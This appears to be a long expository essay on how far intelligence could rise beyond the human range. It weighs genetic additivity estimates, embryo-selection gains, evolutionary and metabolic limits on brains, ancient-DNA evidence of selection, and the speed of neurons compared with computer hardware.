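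If the most intelligent people have fewer genetic faults, they should carry fewer rare variants, since rare variants are generally harmful. Shakeshaft and colleagues describe an early comparison of people with IQs above 150 and ordinary people, which apparently found no such difference. But many rare variants don't affect the brain, and they could hide a modest difference in the ones that do.

Single mutations with large effects exist, but they seem to matter mainly at the bottom of the range. Siblings of people with severe intellectual disability have an average IQ near 100, while siblings of people with mild disability average about 85. Severe disability often comes from a new mutation that neither parent carries, which leaves the rest of the family unaffected. Mild disability runs in families, as we would expect if it results from many inherited variants with small effects.

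### How the figure shrinks

Hsu's calculation also assumes that all variants have equal effects and that genes cause all of the variation. Both assumptions are false, and correcting them lowers the result.

Suppose one variant in ten has ten times the effect of the others. These strong variants would cause about 92 percent of the genetic variance, because variance depends on the square of each effect. But they would provide only about 53 percent of the possible gain, which depends on the effects themselves. People would therefore differ more for the same total gain, so the gain measured in standard deviations would be 42 percent smaller than if all variants had equal effects.

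If heritability is 0.5, the SD of the genetic part of ability is √0.5, or about 0.71, times the SD of the scores. This reduces the gain by another 29 percent.

| Assumptions | Half of people have the harmful version | 10 percent have it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effects, heritability of 1 | 100 SD | 33 SD |
| One variant in ten is ten times stronger | 58 SD | 19 SD |
| Equal effects, heritability of 0.5 | 71 SD | 24 SD |
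| Both corrections | 41 SD | 14 SD |

The smallest of these figures, 14 SD, is more than twice the 6.3 SD expected of the most intelligent person among 8 billion. A different number of variants, or a few very strong ones, would change it again, so the calculation is poor evidence for any particular figure. It better supports the conclusion that the most intelligent human so far is well below the possible maximum, provided that the variants' effects keep adding up.

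### What breeders have achieved

Hsu points out that his conclusion would not surprise plant and animal breeders. Since the end of the nineteenth century, breeders have selected one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. After more than 100 generations, the two strains differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, according to the population geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes. The strains moved in opposite directions, so neither is 32 standard deviations from where it started, but the high-oil strain must be far outside the original range. It was also still responding to selection.

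Breeding has changed chickens as much. A wild hen lays about one egg a month and a farm hen almost one a day, so Hsu thinks that probably no wild hen has ever laid as many as an ordinary modern one. Chickens bred for meat have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. Additive predictions also work for dairy cattle, whose breeders predict milk yield by adding up the effects of many gene variants.

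Gusev finds the comparison with farming baffling. Farmers, unlike human parents, can choose a few males from a huge population, breed a new generation quickly, and control what the animals eat and where they live. This is a good objection to expecting quick results in people, but Hsu used the animals to show what combinations of existing genes can do, however long it takes to assemble them.

A better reason for doubt is that intelligence may not behave like oil content. A plant can store more oil by doing more of what it already does, whereas good reasoning requires many parts of the brain to work well together. Maximising oil also gave wild maize no particular advantage, while our ancestors may have gained a lot from being clever. If so, natural selection could already have made many of the easy improvements. The breeding record shows that the extremes of a natural population need not be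 biological limits, but we can't use it to estimate how far intelligence could rise beyond that of the people we know.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and a clinic can read each embryo's DNA before the parents choose which to implant. The gain in intelligence from this choice is tiny compared with Hsu's figures, but it depends on the same additive predictions and gives researchers a way to test them.

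In their 2014 estimate of the gain, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's possible children, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so this corresponds to a heritability of 0.5. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, which here is about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

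That gain assumes perfect knowledge of each embryo's genetic prospects. In practice a clinic would use a polygenic score. To calculate one, geneticists estimate each variant's effect from a large sample of people, multiply each effect by the number of copies an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and add up the results.

A score can predict well across a population for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. If rich families share certain variants, those variants will predict good test results even if money is the cause. Brothers and sisters mostly share their family's circumstances, so researchers need to check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses that this check is especially important for companies that sell embryo selection, since their customers are comparing siblings.

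*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, by Wolfram and colleagues, tests a new genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank and 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten. In the British sample, the score's correlation with test results was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families. The second figure is about 88 percent of the first, which suggests that family circumstances explain little of the score's predictive power. After the researchers corrected for the unreliability of the tests, the within-family correlation was about 0.45 for the two samples combined.

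This result calls for caution because all the authors work for Herasight, an embryo-selection company, and own shares in it. They also kept their method of constructing the score secret. One reviewer strongly recommended that the journal reject the paper for this reason. The editors published it anyway, but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much variation the score predicts. When the company's researchers repeated their tests with a score made from published data, it also kept most of its predictive power within families. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* is less favourable, describing cognitive and educational traits as the ones for which family-level influences are most evident.

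Researchers developed the score with data from people of European ancestry, so its effect was only about two thirds as large among African American children as among European Americans. This is another reason why the average scores of two groups cannot show whether the groups differ genetically in ability.

A correlation of 0.45 is enough to work out the expected gain. The best of ten embryos will be about 1.54 SD above the family average on the score. Siblings vary less than the whole population, by a factor of about √0.5. If r is the within-family estimate, the gain in IQ points is therefore

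$$1.54 \times \sqrt{0.5} \times r \times 15 \approx 16.3\,r$$

For r = 0.45, this is about 7 points.

Gusev obtained a slightly lower number from independent data. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain about 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. Gusev treated this as the most that any score of this kind could predict, and calculated a gain of about 6 points. The scores available in 2024 explained only 4.9 percent, which would give a gain of about 3.5 points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

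The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Without the correction for unreliable tests, the British result of 0.36 also implies a gain of about 6 points. If parents want to know the difference in ability between two children, the corrected figure is the better estimate, because a noisy test hides part of that difference.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on figures from 2016 and 2017, put the limit for common variants at about 9 points. Hsu had forecast 15 or more. Under the formula, a gain of 15 points would require an r of about 0.92, so the score would have to capture about 85 percent of the variance, well above the Swedish estimate for all genes together.

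| Estimate | r | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu's forecast | 0.92 | 15 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect prediction | 0.71 | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, all common variants | 0.57 | 9 points |
| Wolfram and colleagues, corrected for test reliability | 0.45 | 7 points |
| Gusev, upper limit | 0.37 | 6 points |
| Gusev, scores available in 2024 | 0.22 | 3.5 points |

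All of these figures assume ten healthy embryos, any of which could become a baby. Many couples have about five, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant or end in a miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for real groups of patients, using the best genetic score of 2016, and found an expected gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Selecting from more embryos would not help much. *How to Make Superbabies*, an article that favours genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points with ten embryos, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. Each embryo gets a random mixture of its parents' variants, so nearly all will have close to the average number of helpful ones.

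Repeated selection could raise intelligence further. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and choose again. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing the method in its current form in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom thought each cycle might take six months or less, so a laboratory could fit many generations into the time one child takes to grow up. If ten rounds each gained the full 11.5 points, the total would be 115 points, or nearly 8 SD. That would exceed the best of 8 billion people but fall far below Hsu's 100 SD. Selection uses up variation, so later rounds would probably gain less unless the laboratory started with many donors.

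Most of Gusev's criticisms concern what parents can achieve by choosing embryos, and there the evidence favours Gusev over Hsu's early forecast. The criticisms weaken the claim about what is possible much less. If genes explained only 14 percent of the variance, the lowest figure in the earlier calculation would fall from 14 SD to about 7 SD, which is still slightly above the highest intelligence we should expect among 8 billion people.

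### Would the effects keep adding up?

Twin studies provide some evidence that the effects of gene variants add up. If intelligence depended on rare combinations of genes, identical twins, who share every combination, would be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. In Sweden they were less than twice as similar. Shakeshaft and colleagues also looked at the top 5 percent, the men with IQs above about 125. The identical twins of these men averaged 1.39 SD above the mean, and the fraternal twins averaged 0.95 SD. Genes explained a little under half of the gap between the top group and everyone else, and they appeared to be the same genes that affect ordinary differences in intelligence.

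Couples tend to resemble each other in intelligence, which weakens this evidence because it makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and can hide the effects of combinations of gene variants. The study also could not distinguish between people within the top 5 percent, so it provides no specific evidence about those at 4 or 5 SD above the mean.

Hsu gives a reason why effects should look additive even if genes interact strongly. If 10 percent of people have the harmful version at one place in the genome and 10 percent have it at another, only 1 percent have both. Any interaction between the two affects few people, so it contributes little to the overall variation. For the same reason, the additive pattern among ordinary people cannot rule out interactions that would matter in a very unusual genome.

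The 33 SD estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. In the model with rare harmful versions, the average person carries 1,000 of them, someone at 4 SD, roughly where useful data end, carries about 880, and the ideal genome carries none. A relationship that looks linear between 1,000 and 880 may not stay linear down to zero. If several faults together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, removing the first few hundred would help most, and 33 SD would be too high. The estimate could also be too low if the effects of variants multiply. Suppose that each helpful variant either adds 1 point to a score of 100 or multiplies the score by 1.01. Five such variants would give 105 under the first rule and 105.1 under the second, a difference that no study could detect. Five hundred would give 600 under the first and about 14,500 under the second.

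There are also biological reasons to expect the gains to slow down. Several variants might each raise the level of the same brain chemical. Each might help people who have too little of it, but someone with all of them might have too much, which would be harmful. A variant that enlarges part of the brain helps only while the skull has room for it.

This worry is weaker in the model with rare faults, where the ideal genome has, at every place, the version that 90 percent of people have. At any two places, about 81 percent of people already have both of these versions. If the two worked badly together, most people would already be suffering from it. This argument is weaker for combinations of dozens or hundreds of variants, which nobody carries, and it fails for variants that half the population has.

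Another difficulty is that raising intelligence genetically could have unwanted effects on other traits. Gusev cites genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism and −0.25 for conscientiousness, so variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a higher chance of autism and lower conscientiousness. These correlations are so weak that they hardly matter for a gain of a few IQ points. But if the genetic component of intelligence rose by 10 standard deviations and the relationship held, the genetic tendency to autism would rise by about 2 standard deviations.

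Wolfram and colleagues found little sign of harm when they compared their score with 20 psychological traits in American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and fewer sleep problems, and they had no more autistic traits. But these were ordinary children, and the researchers did not compare siblings in this part of the study. A designer could also avoid variants that cause harm in other ways, though the gain in intelligence would be smaller.

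Building the ideal genome would involve another obstacle. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but lie close to one that does, and parents usually pass on the two together. This doesn't matter when choosing an embryo, which inherits both, but editing only the variant in the score would have no effect. Some associations may also reflect families rather than biology. Gusev points to a study of IQ in UK Biobank in which the direct effects of children's genes had a correlation of −0.59 with the indirect effects associated with their parents' genes. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this. Not knowing which variants matter would prevent someone from building the ideal genome, but it doesn't change the effect that genome would have.

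The best check on the extrapolation would be someone already far outside the normal range for genetic reasons. For height, one such person is Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player who is about 7 SD taller than average. Many people that tall have a disorder of the pituitary gland, which controls growth, but Bradley does not. Geneticists found that he had inherited an exceptionally large number of ordinary variants that make people taller, as an additive score would predict. So, at least for height, small effects can still add up well outside the usual range.

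Bradley is only one man, and the researchers studied him because he was tall. A fairer test would start with people who have extremely high scores and then measure their heights, since some of them might be no taller than average. His 7 SD is also only half the lowest figure in the earlier calculation. Nobody has found a similar case for intelligence, and existing tests could not reliably identify one.

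## Why did evolution not make people smarter?

If Hsu is right, the human population already contains the gene variants for a person far more intelligent than anyone who has lived. One objection is that if greater intelligence was within reach and worth having, natural selection should have produced it long ago. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and allies for millions of years, and intelligence presumably helped them with all three. Perhaps the human brain is already close to the best possible, or the drawbacks of being any cleverer would have outweighed the benefits.

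Part of the answer is that selection acts only weakly on each genetic variant. In Hsu's two models, a single variant changes IQ by 0.3 or 0.5 points, which would hardly affect how many children someone raises. Selection may therefore remove slightly harmful variants no faster than new mutations add them. This explains why people fall short of the best version of the human design, but not why the design isn't better.

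### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this objection into a test for any proposed human enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If we have no good answer, we should suspect that the change has a hidden drawback. The paper describes three kinds of good answer, and all three apply to intelligence.

One reason is that the trade-offs were different when our brains evolved. A brain that needed more food would have been dangerous in a famine, but most people in rich countries can easily eat more. The demands on our brains were different too. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, and hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten. They needed to notice a predator at the edge of their vision, whereas an office worker needs to ignore distractions for hours. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg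 and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve our mathematics and reading, because there has been little selection for either. These changes might leave less of the brain for smell or navigation, which many people would accept.

Another answer is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is different from what we want. In many modern societies, people with higher IQs have fewer children. Someone might reasonably want to be better at mathematics even if it doesn't lead to more descendants. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if we can't say how a change would have reduced our ancestors' fertility or survival, it may do so in a way we haven't thought of, such as by causing a disease.

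Finally, evolution cannot produce some designs. Cells cannot make high-performance silicon chips, even if they would be useful in the brain. Evolution also proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be an improvement or at least do little harm. The appendix may persist for this reason. Our ancestors might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could not remove it gradually. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 gene copies to half of them.

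For machines, the limits on what cells can build matter most. Much of the caution behind the test doesn't apply to engineers designing a computer, because they aren't adjusting a delicate organism they barely understand. But the test is also less useful to them, since evolution's inability to make silicon chips explains why brains don't contain them without showing that a machine made of chips can outthink a brain.

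### The costs of a sharper mind

The opposing argument is that natural selection has already balanced our mental abilities against one another, so improving one usually makes something else worse.

Concentration is a good example. Suppose someone works through a series of tasks, each with diminishing returns. After t seconds on a task the payoff is 1 − e^(−0.6t), and it takes 5 seconds to switch to the next one. The payoff per second is

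$$\frac{1-e^{-0.6t}}{t+5}$$

This rate is highest, at about 0.104 per second, if the person switches after roughly 3 seconds. Someone who gives up after 1 second earns 0.075 per second, and someone who persists for 10 seconds earns 0.067. A drug that improved concentration would help the person who gives up early and harm the one who persists.

Some experiments with drugs fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. On a word-association task, amphetamines have helped people who were doing badly and hindered those who were doing well.

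Improving one ability can also make another worse. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because to him they changed with each shade of expression. Most of us forget these details and remember the features that stay the same.

If selection has found the best balance between two abilities, the loss in one will outweigh any further gain in the other. This implies that a human mind better at everything is extremely unlikely.

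That conclusion doesn't fit well with the general factor, g. If mental abilities mostly traded off against each other, people who did well on one test would tend to do badly on others, but psychologists find the opposite. Intelligence could still trade off against something the tests don't measure, such as health or food. The attention example also assumes that the improvement would be more persistence, when a more intelligent person might instead be better at judging when to switch. So the argument gives good reason to distrust a pill that promises to make everyone brilliant. It is much weaker evidence of a limit on minds in general, because the balance it describes is between the parts of a human brain, under the conditions in which our ancestors lived.

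### Energy, neurons and the birth canal

The best-known drawbacks of a bigger brain are physical. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but the energy used per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4. A brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for each billion neurons, so a human brain with 86 billion would need 516, equivalent to 25 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the more usual figure of about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, about as much as a small light bulb.

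Doubling the number of neurons would therefore take another 400 to 500 kilocalories a day. That is one extra meal for us, but a forager who collected 300 kilocalories an hour would have to work up to 1 hour and 40 minutes longer every day, and one who collected 600 an hour up to 50 minutes longer. This was a serious burden but not a fixed limit on brain size, because it depended on how efficiently people foraged, as *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* emphasises. Earlier researchers had estimated our ancestors' food supply from ten other primate species, most of which live on plants, and concluded that primates must trade body size against number of neurons. The paper argues that their model left out the extra meat and fat that early humans probably ate, and it disputes that brains could grow only once people had learned to cook.

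More neurons also take up more room, and how much more depends on the kind of animal. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are larger too. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rat has 200 million neurons in a brain of 1.8 grams. If a rodent had as many neurons as we do, its brain would weigh at least 16 kilograms. Ours weighs about 1.5 kilograms, roughly as expected for a primate with that many neurons.

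The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Nothing in the way primate brains scale suggests that ours had to stop at this size, since by the same pattern a primate with twice as many neurons would have a brain of about 3 kilograms.

Brain size alone isn't enough, though. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, while humans have about 16 billion in just the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our reasoning.

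These counts are uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) points out that the famous figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. The only other study that Goriely could find used the brains of five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion. With so few brains, the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. The lightest of the women's brains, at 1,014 grams, had about 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had about 63 billion. Comparisons between species may still hold, because the differences between a mouse and a human are so large, but brain size may be a poor guide to which of two people has more neurons.

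Childbirth limits the size of a baby's head. A newborn's head is roughly 9.5 centimetres across, and the narrowest part of the birth canal is about 10. Doubling a brain's volume without changing its shape makes it 26 percent wider, so a baby born with a brain twice as large would have a head about 12 centimetres across. A wider pelvis would make walking upright less efficient. Babies could do more of their growing after birth, but they would then be helpless for longer, which was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. Caesarean sections have removed part of this constraint.

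Our DNA may show traces of this trade-off. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied a set of regions that changed quickly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The regions make up less than 0.1 percent of the genome. Among 350 children, variants in them predicted language ability but not nonverbal IQ. A polygenic score based on these variants has stayed level for about 20,000 years, although a similar score for the rest of the genome has risen. The researchers think this is because the variants improve language but also enlarge babies' heads and make births more difficult. In a large group of American children, those with higher scores had more birth complications and better cognitive results. However, the method searched for the combinations of outcomes that best matched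 the score, so it will have exaggerated the strength of both links. The findings make it plausible, but do not yet prove, that difficult births limited the evolution of language ability.

### How much would a bigger brain help?

Brain size correlates only modestly with intelligence among people. Bostrom and Sandberg gave a correlation of about 0.33, and Bostrom and colleagues later gave 0.4. Both figures rest on reviews published in 2009 or earlier. At these correlations, brain size accounts for about 11 to 16 percent of the variance in intelligence, and someone whose brain is 1 SD larger than the mean would score 5 or 6 IQ points higher on average.

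Brain size accounts for at most 16 percent of the variance in intelligence, and even this may overstate the effect of extra size, because good childhood nutrition could increase both. People with brains of the same volume can differ enormously in ability, so selection might have raised intelligence considerably without making heads larger. The birth canal therefore can't fully explain why intelligence stopped rising where it did.

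Wiring is also a problem for larger brains, because it would soon fill the skull if each neuron stayed connected to the same share of the others. Herculano-Houzel's chapter reports that primates avoid this by giving a smaller share of neurons long-distance connections as the cortex grows. The number of neurons that send a fibre into the white matter, which carries these connections, grows only as N^0.841, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex. The average length of these fibres grows as N^0.242. Doubling the neurons in the cortex would therefore reduce the share with long-distance connections by about 10 percent and make the average fibre 18 percent longer.

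Longer fibres mean longer delays. The fibres stay about the same thickness in larger primate brains, so signals should not travel much faster, and one that took 20 milliseconds to arrive would take nearly 24. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster but take up more space. An 18 percent increase in delay does not seem enough to rule out a cleverer brain. But the drawbacks keep growing with size. In a brain with a hundred times as many neurons, the connections would be about three times as long, and the share of neurons making them would be less than half what it is now.

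A machine escapes most of these constraints. It doesn't have to pass through a pelvis, grow from a single cell or survive a famine, and its owners can give it far more than 20 watts. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the Frontier supercomputer uses 21 million watts, enough for about a million human brains. Engineers might struggle for a long time to match the brain's efficiency, but efficiency matters less for a machine supplied by a power station than it did for people who had to forage for food.

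Moving information takes energy and time in machines too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example from modern hardware, in which adding two numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much. Bigger computers also need longer connections, though signals travel through them much faster than through nerves.

### Ten thousand years of selection

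If human intelligence had reached its limit long ago, the genetic variants associated with it should not have become steadily more common since. Geneticists can now check this using ancient DNA. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 modern people.

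The main difficulty is migration, which can make a variant common in a region even if it gave nobody an advantage. The researchers therefore measured how closely people were related to one another, and tested whether knowing when they lived helped predict their variants better than relatedness alone. The polygenic score for height appeared to change dramatically over time, but the trend disappeared once the researchers accounted for relatedness.

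Unlike the score for height, the score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 SD over ten thousand years, with a margin of error of 0.12. The scores for household income and years of schooling also rose, by 1.12 and 0.63 SD. Most of the selection took place more than 2,000 years ago. It was spread very thinly across the genome, and the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions before these three signals faded.

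The result doesn't depend on studies of Europeans alone, which is one reason to trust it. Akbari and colleagues found the same trend when they used East Asian data to estimate how genetic variants affect schooling. Hidden traces of European migrations could not easily explain this, because East Asian populations have a different history. Estimates from family studies also suggested the same trend, although this evidence was weaker.

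The rise of 0.74 SD is measured in SDs of the polygenic score, not of intelligence, so it does not mean that average IQ went up by 11 points (0.74 × 15). If the score correlated at 0.45 with intelligence, as the best recent one does within families, the rise would correspond to about 5 IQ points. The genetic change could have been larger, since any such score misses many variants, or smaller, since a variant that helps someone pass a test in modern Britain may have had a quite different effect on a Bronze Age farmer.

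Akbari and colleagues emphasise this last problem. Most of the people in the study could not read and had no schools or household incomes, so selection cannot have acted on these traits as we measure them. Many of the variants linked to higher test scores are also linked to less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason. The researchers could not tell whether the schooling trend came from cognitive ability or from other qualities that keep people in education. Selection can also change direction. In Iceland during the last century, people with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, the reverse of the long-term trend.

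The study found no signal for brain volume. If the variants made people more intelligent, they apparently did so without making brains noticeably larger, which is consistent with the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. The study doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. But if even part of the trend reflects better reasoning, brains in this region were not at their limit 10,000 years ago, and there is no particular reason to think they had reached it when the trend faded 2,000 years ago.

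### The least intelligent species that could do it

In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. His argument is that culture changes faster than brains evolve. Once a species is clever enough to farm, write and build on earlier discoveries, it can go from villages to computers in about 12,000 years. That is about 400 human generations, too few for selection to change its brain very much. Even the trend in the ancient DNA amounts to less than 1 SD. The first species to cross the threshold should therefore still be close to it when it starts asking how intelligent a species can be. Humans could also be near the maximum only if the maximum lay just above the threshold, which would be quite a coincidence.

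The obvious objection is that people did not start farming as soon as they were clever enough. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers all over the world for tens of thousands of years. Then, within a few thousand years, many groups isolated from each other took up farming. They probably did not all become more intelligent at the same time. A change in the climate is a much better explanation, because the end of the last ice age brought the stable growing seasons that early farmers needed. The ancient DNA doesn't support a sudden rise in intelligence before farming either, since the trend it shows comes mostly from the period after farming had begun in the Near East.

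If the climate determined when farming began, our ancestors may have become capable of civilisation long before then. This weakens the argument, but perhaps not by much. The last ice age began about 115,000 years ago, whereas the evolution of humans from apes took millions of years. A species that became capable of civilisation early in the ice age would have had some time to become cleverer before the ice age ended, but only a small fraction of the time its brain had taken to evolve.

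It is harder to explain why nobody built a civilisation before the ice age. Our species is around 200,000 years old or more, and the climate was warm for thousands of years before the ice returned. Perhaps people then were not yet intelligent enough, which would fit Bostrom's claim. Or perhaps they were, but lacked something else, such as a large enough population or enough inherited knowledge about plants. In that case, the date when civilisation began is weak evidence of how close we are to the minimum intelligence needed to build one.

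## What follows from the slowness of neurons?

Evolution also had to build brains out of slow parts. Bostrom's 2014 book, excerpted by AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares neurons with computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

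A processor does far less in one cycle than a brain does between two spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send when they fire. So a machine whose processor runs millions of times faster than neurons would not necessarily think millions of times faster than a person. The chip in a pocket calculator is also much faster than a neuron, but nobody supposes that it thinks quickly. The speed advantage matters only to the extent that it remains when the hardware has to do as much work as a brain.

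Faster signals let a machine be large without becoming slow. If any two parts of a brain had to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain could be no more than 60 centimetres across. With the same limit, a machine that used light to send signals could be up to 1,500 kilometres across.

Signals still take longer to cross a larger machine, though. Jacob Cannell, in the online article *Brain Efficiency*, points out that the fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres between spikes, and that electrical signals travel at most about that far in one computer clock cycle. Light would take a third of a microsecond to cross a machine 100 metres wide, which is too long to keep all its parts synchronised at 2 gigahertz. But signals could still cross it 3 million times a second, thousands of times as often as they can cross a brain.

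### A thousand steps for every spike

Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for the extra work in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. They assume that the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second and that a transistor can switch at least a billion times a second. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one spike. The machine would still be 10,000 times faster:

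$$\frac{10^9 \text{ switches per second}}{10^2 \text{ spikes per second} \times 10^3 \text{ switches per spike}} = 10^4$$

At that speed, a year of thinking would take about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard a thousand switches per spike as generous, because that would cover a spike whose strength changed 999 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before. A simpler machine that treated each neuron as either firing or silent, with hard-wired rules for what happens next, could run at the full speed of its transistors. But they doubt that it would think as a brain does, because real spikes vary more than this and a hard-wired machine could not learn.

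Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of a thousand switches covers only the information that a spike passes on. They don't claim that a thousand switches would simulate a neuron down to its chemistry, and the figure leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps in a row that computation takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand. They are arguing about what physics allows, and don't predict how fast any particular AI will run.

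The calculation also leaves out how many transistors would have to work in parallel. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one transistor per synapse, this would require between 1,000 and 10,000 chips with 100 billion transistors each. Computers use fewer chips by having each circuit handle many synapses in turn, which removes much of their speed advantage.

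### The hundred-step rule

Most people can recognise a friend's face in about half a second. If neurons fire at most 200 times a second, there is time for only about 100 steps (0.5 × 200) in which one neuron's firing affects another. Intelligence Explosion's online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* traces this limit to a 1982 paper by J. A. Feldman and Dana Ballard. Bostrom thinks a quick judgement may take only a few dozen steps.

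The rule limits the length of the chain, but not the amount of computing, since a huge number of neurons can work at each step. Brains therefore have to solve urgent problems with computations that are very wide and very shallow. If the best way to recognise an object took 1,000 steps in a row, evolution could not have used it. A reader's comment under *Brain Efficiency* compares brains to a programmer who must calculate the sine of an angle within 2 clock cycles, and so has to store an enormous table of answers and look up the right one. With 200 cycles, the programmer could work out the answer using almost no memory. Brains may use a great many neurons on jobs that a faster machine could do with much less hardware.

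Cannell replied that long chains of steps use energy that is easy to overlook, because a processor must keep fetching data from distant memory. A parallel design that stores data where it uses them may need less energy, even if it performs more operations. Both views can be right, since a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. Brains have no part fast enough to serve as the serial processor.

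Slow, careful thought can use far longer chains of neural steps, because each judgement can build on the last. A mathematician working for eight hours has time for up to 5.8 million steps. A 2-gigahertz processor runs 5.8 million cycles in 3 milliseconds, though it does much less in each cycle than the brain does in each step.

### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour looks even slower than neurons do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2^20). A player takes a few seconds to think of the thing, and 20 bits over a few seconds is 10 bits a second or less.

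Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. Zheng and Meister count 5 characters to a word. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. The rate is therefore

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Meister explained to The Transmitter that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 (about 2^10) different strings of letters in the next second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they leave the text unchanged.

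Slow fingers could explain the typist's rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The rates for other activities are similar:

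| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Some of these figures are several times higher than 10 bits a second, partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for speech when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. But even 50 bits a second is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

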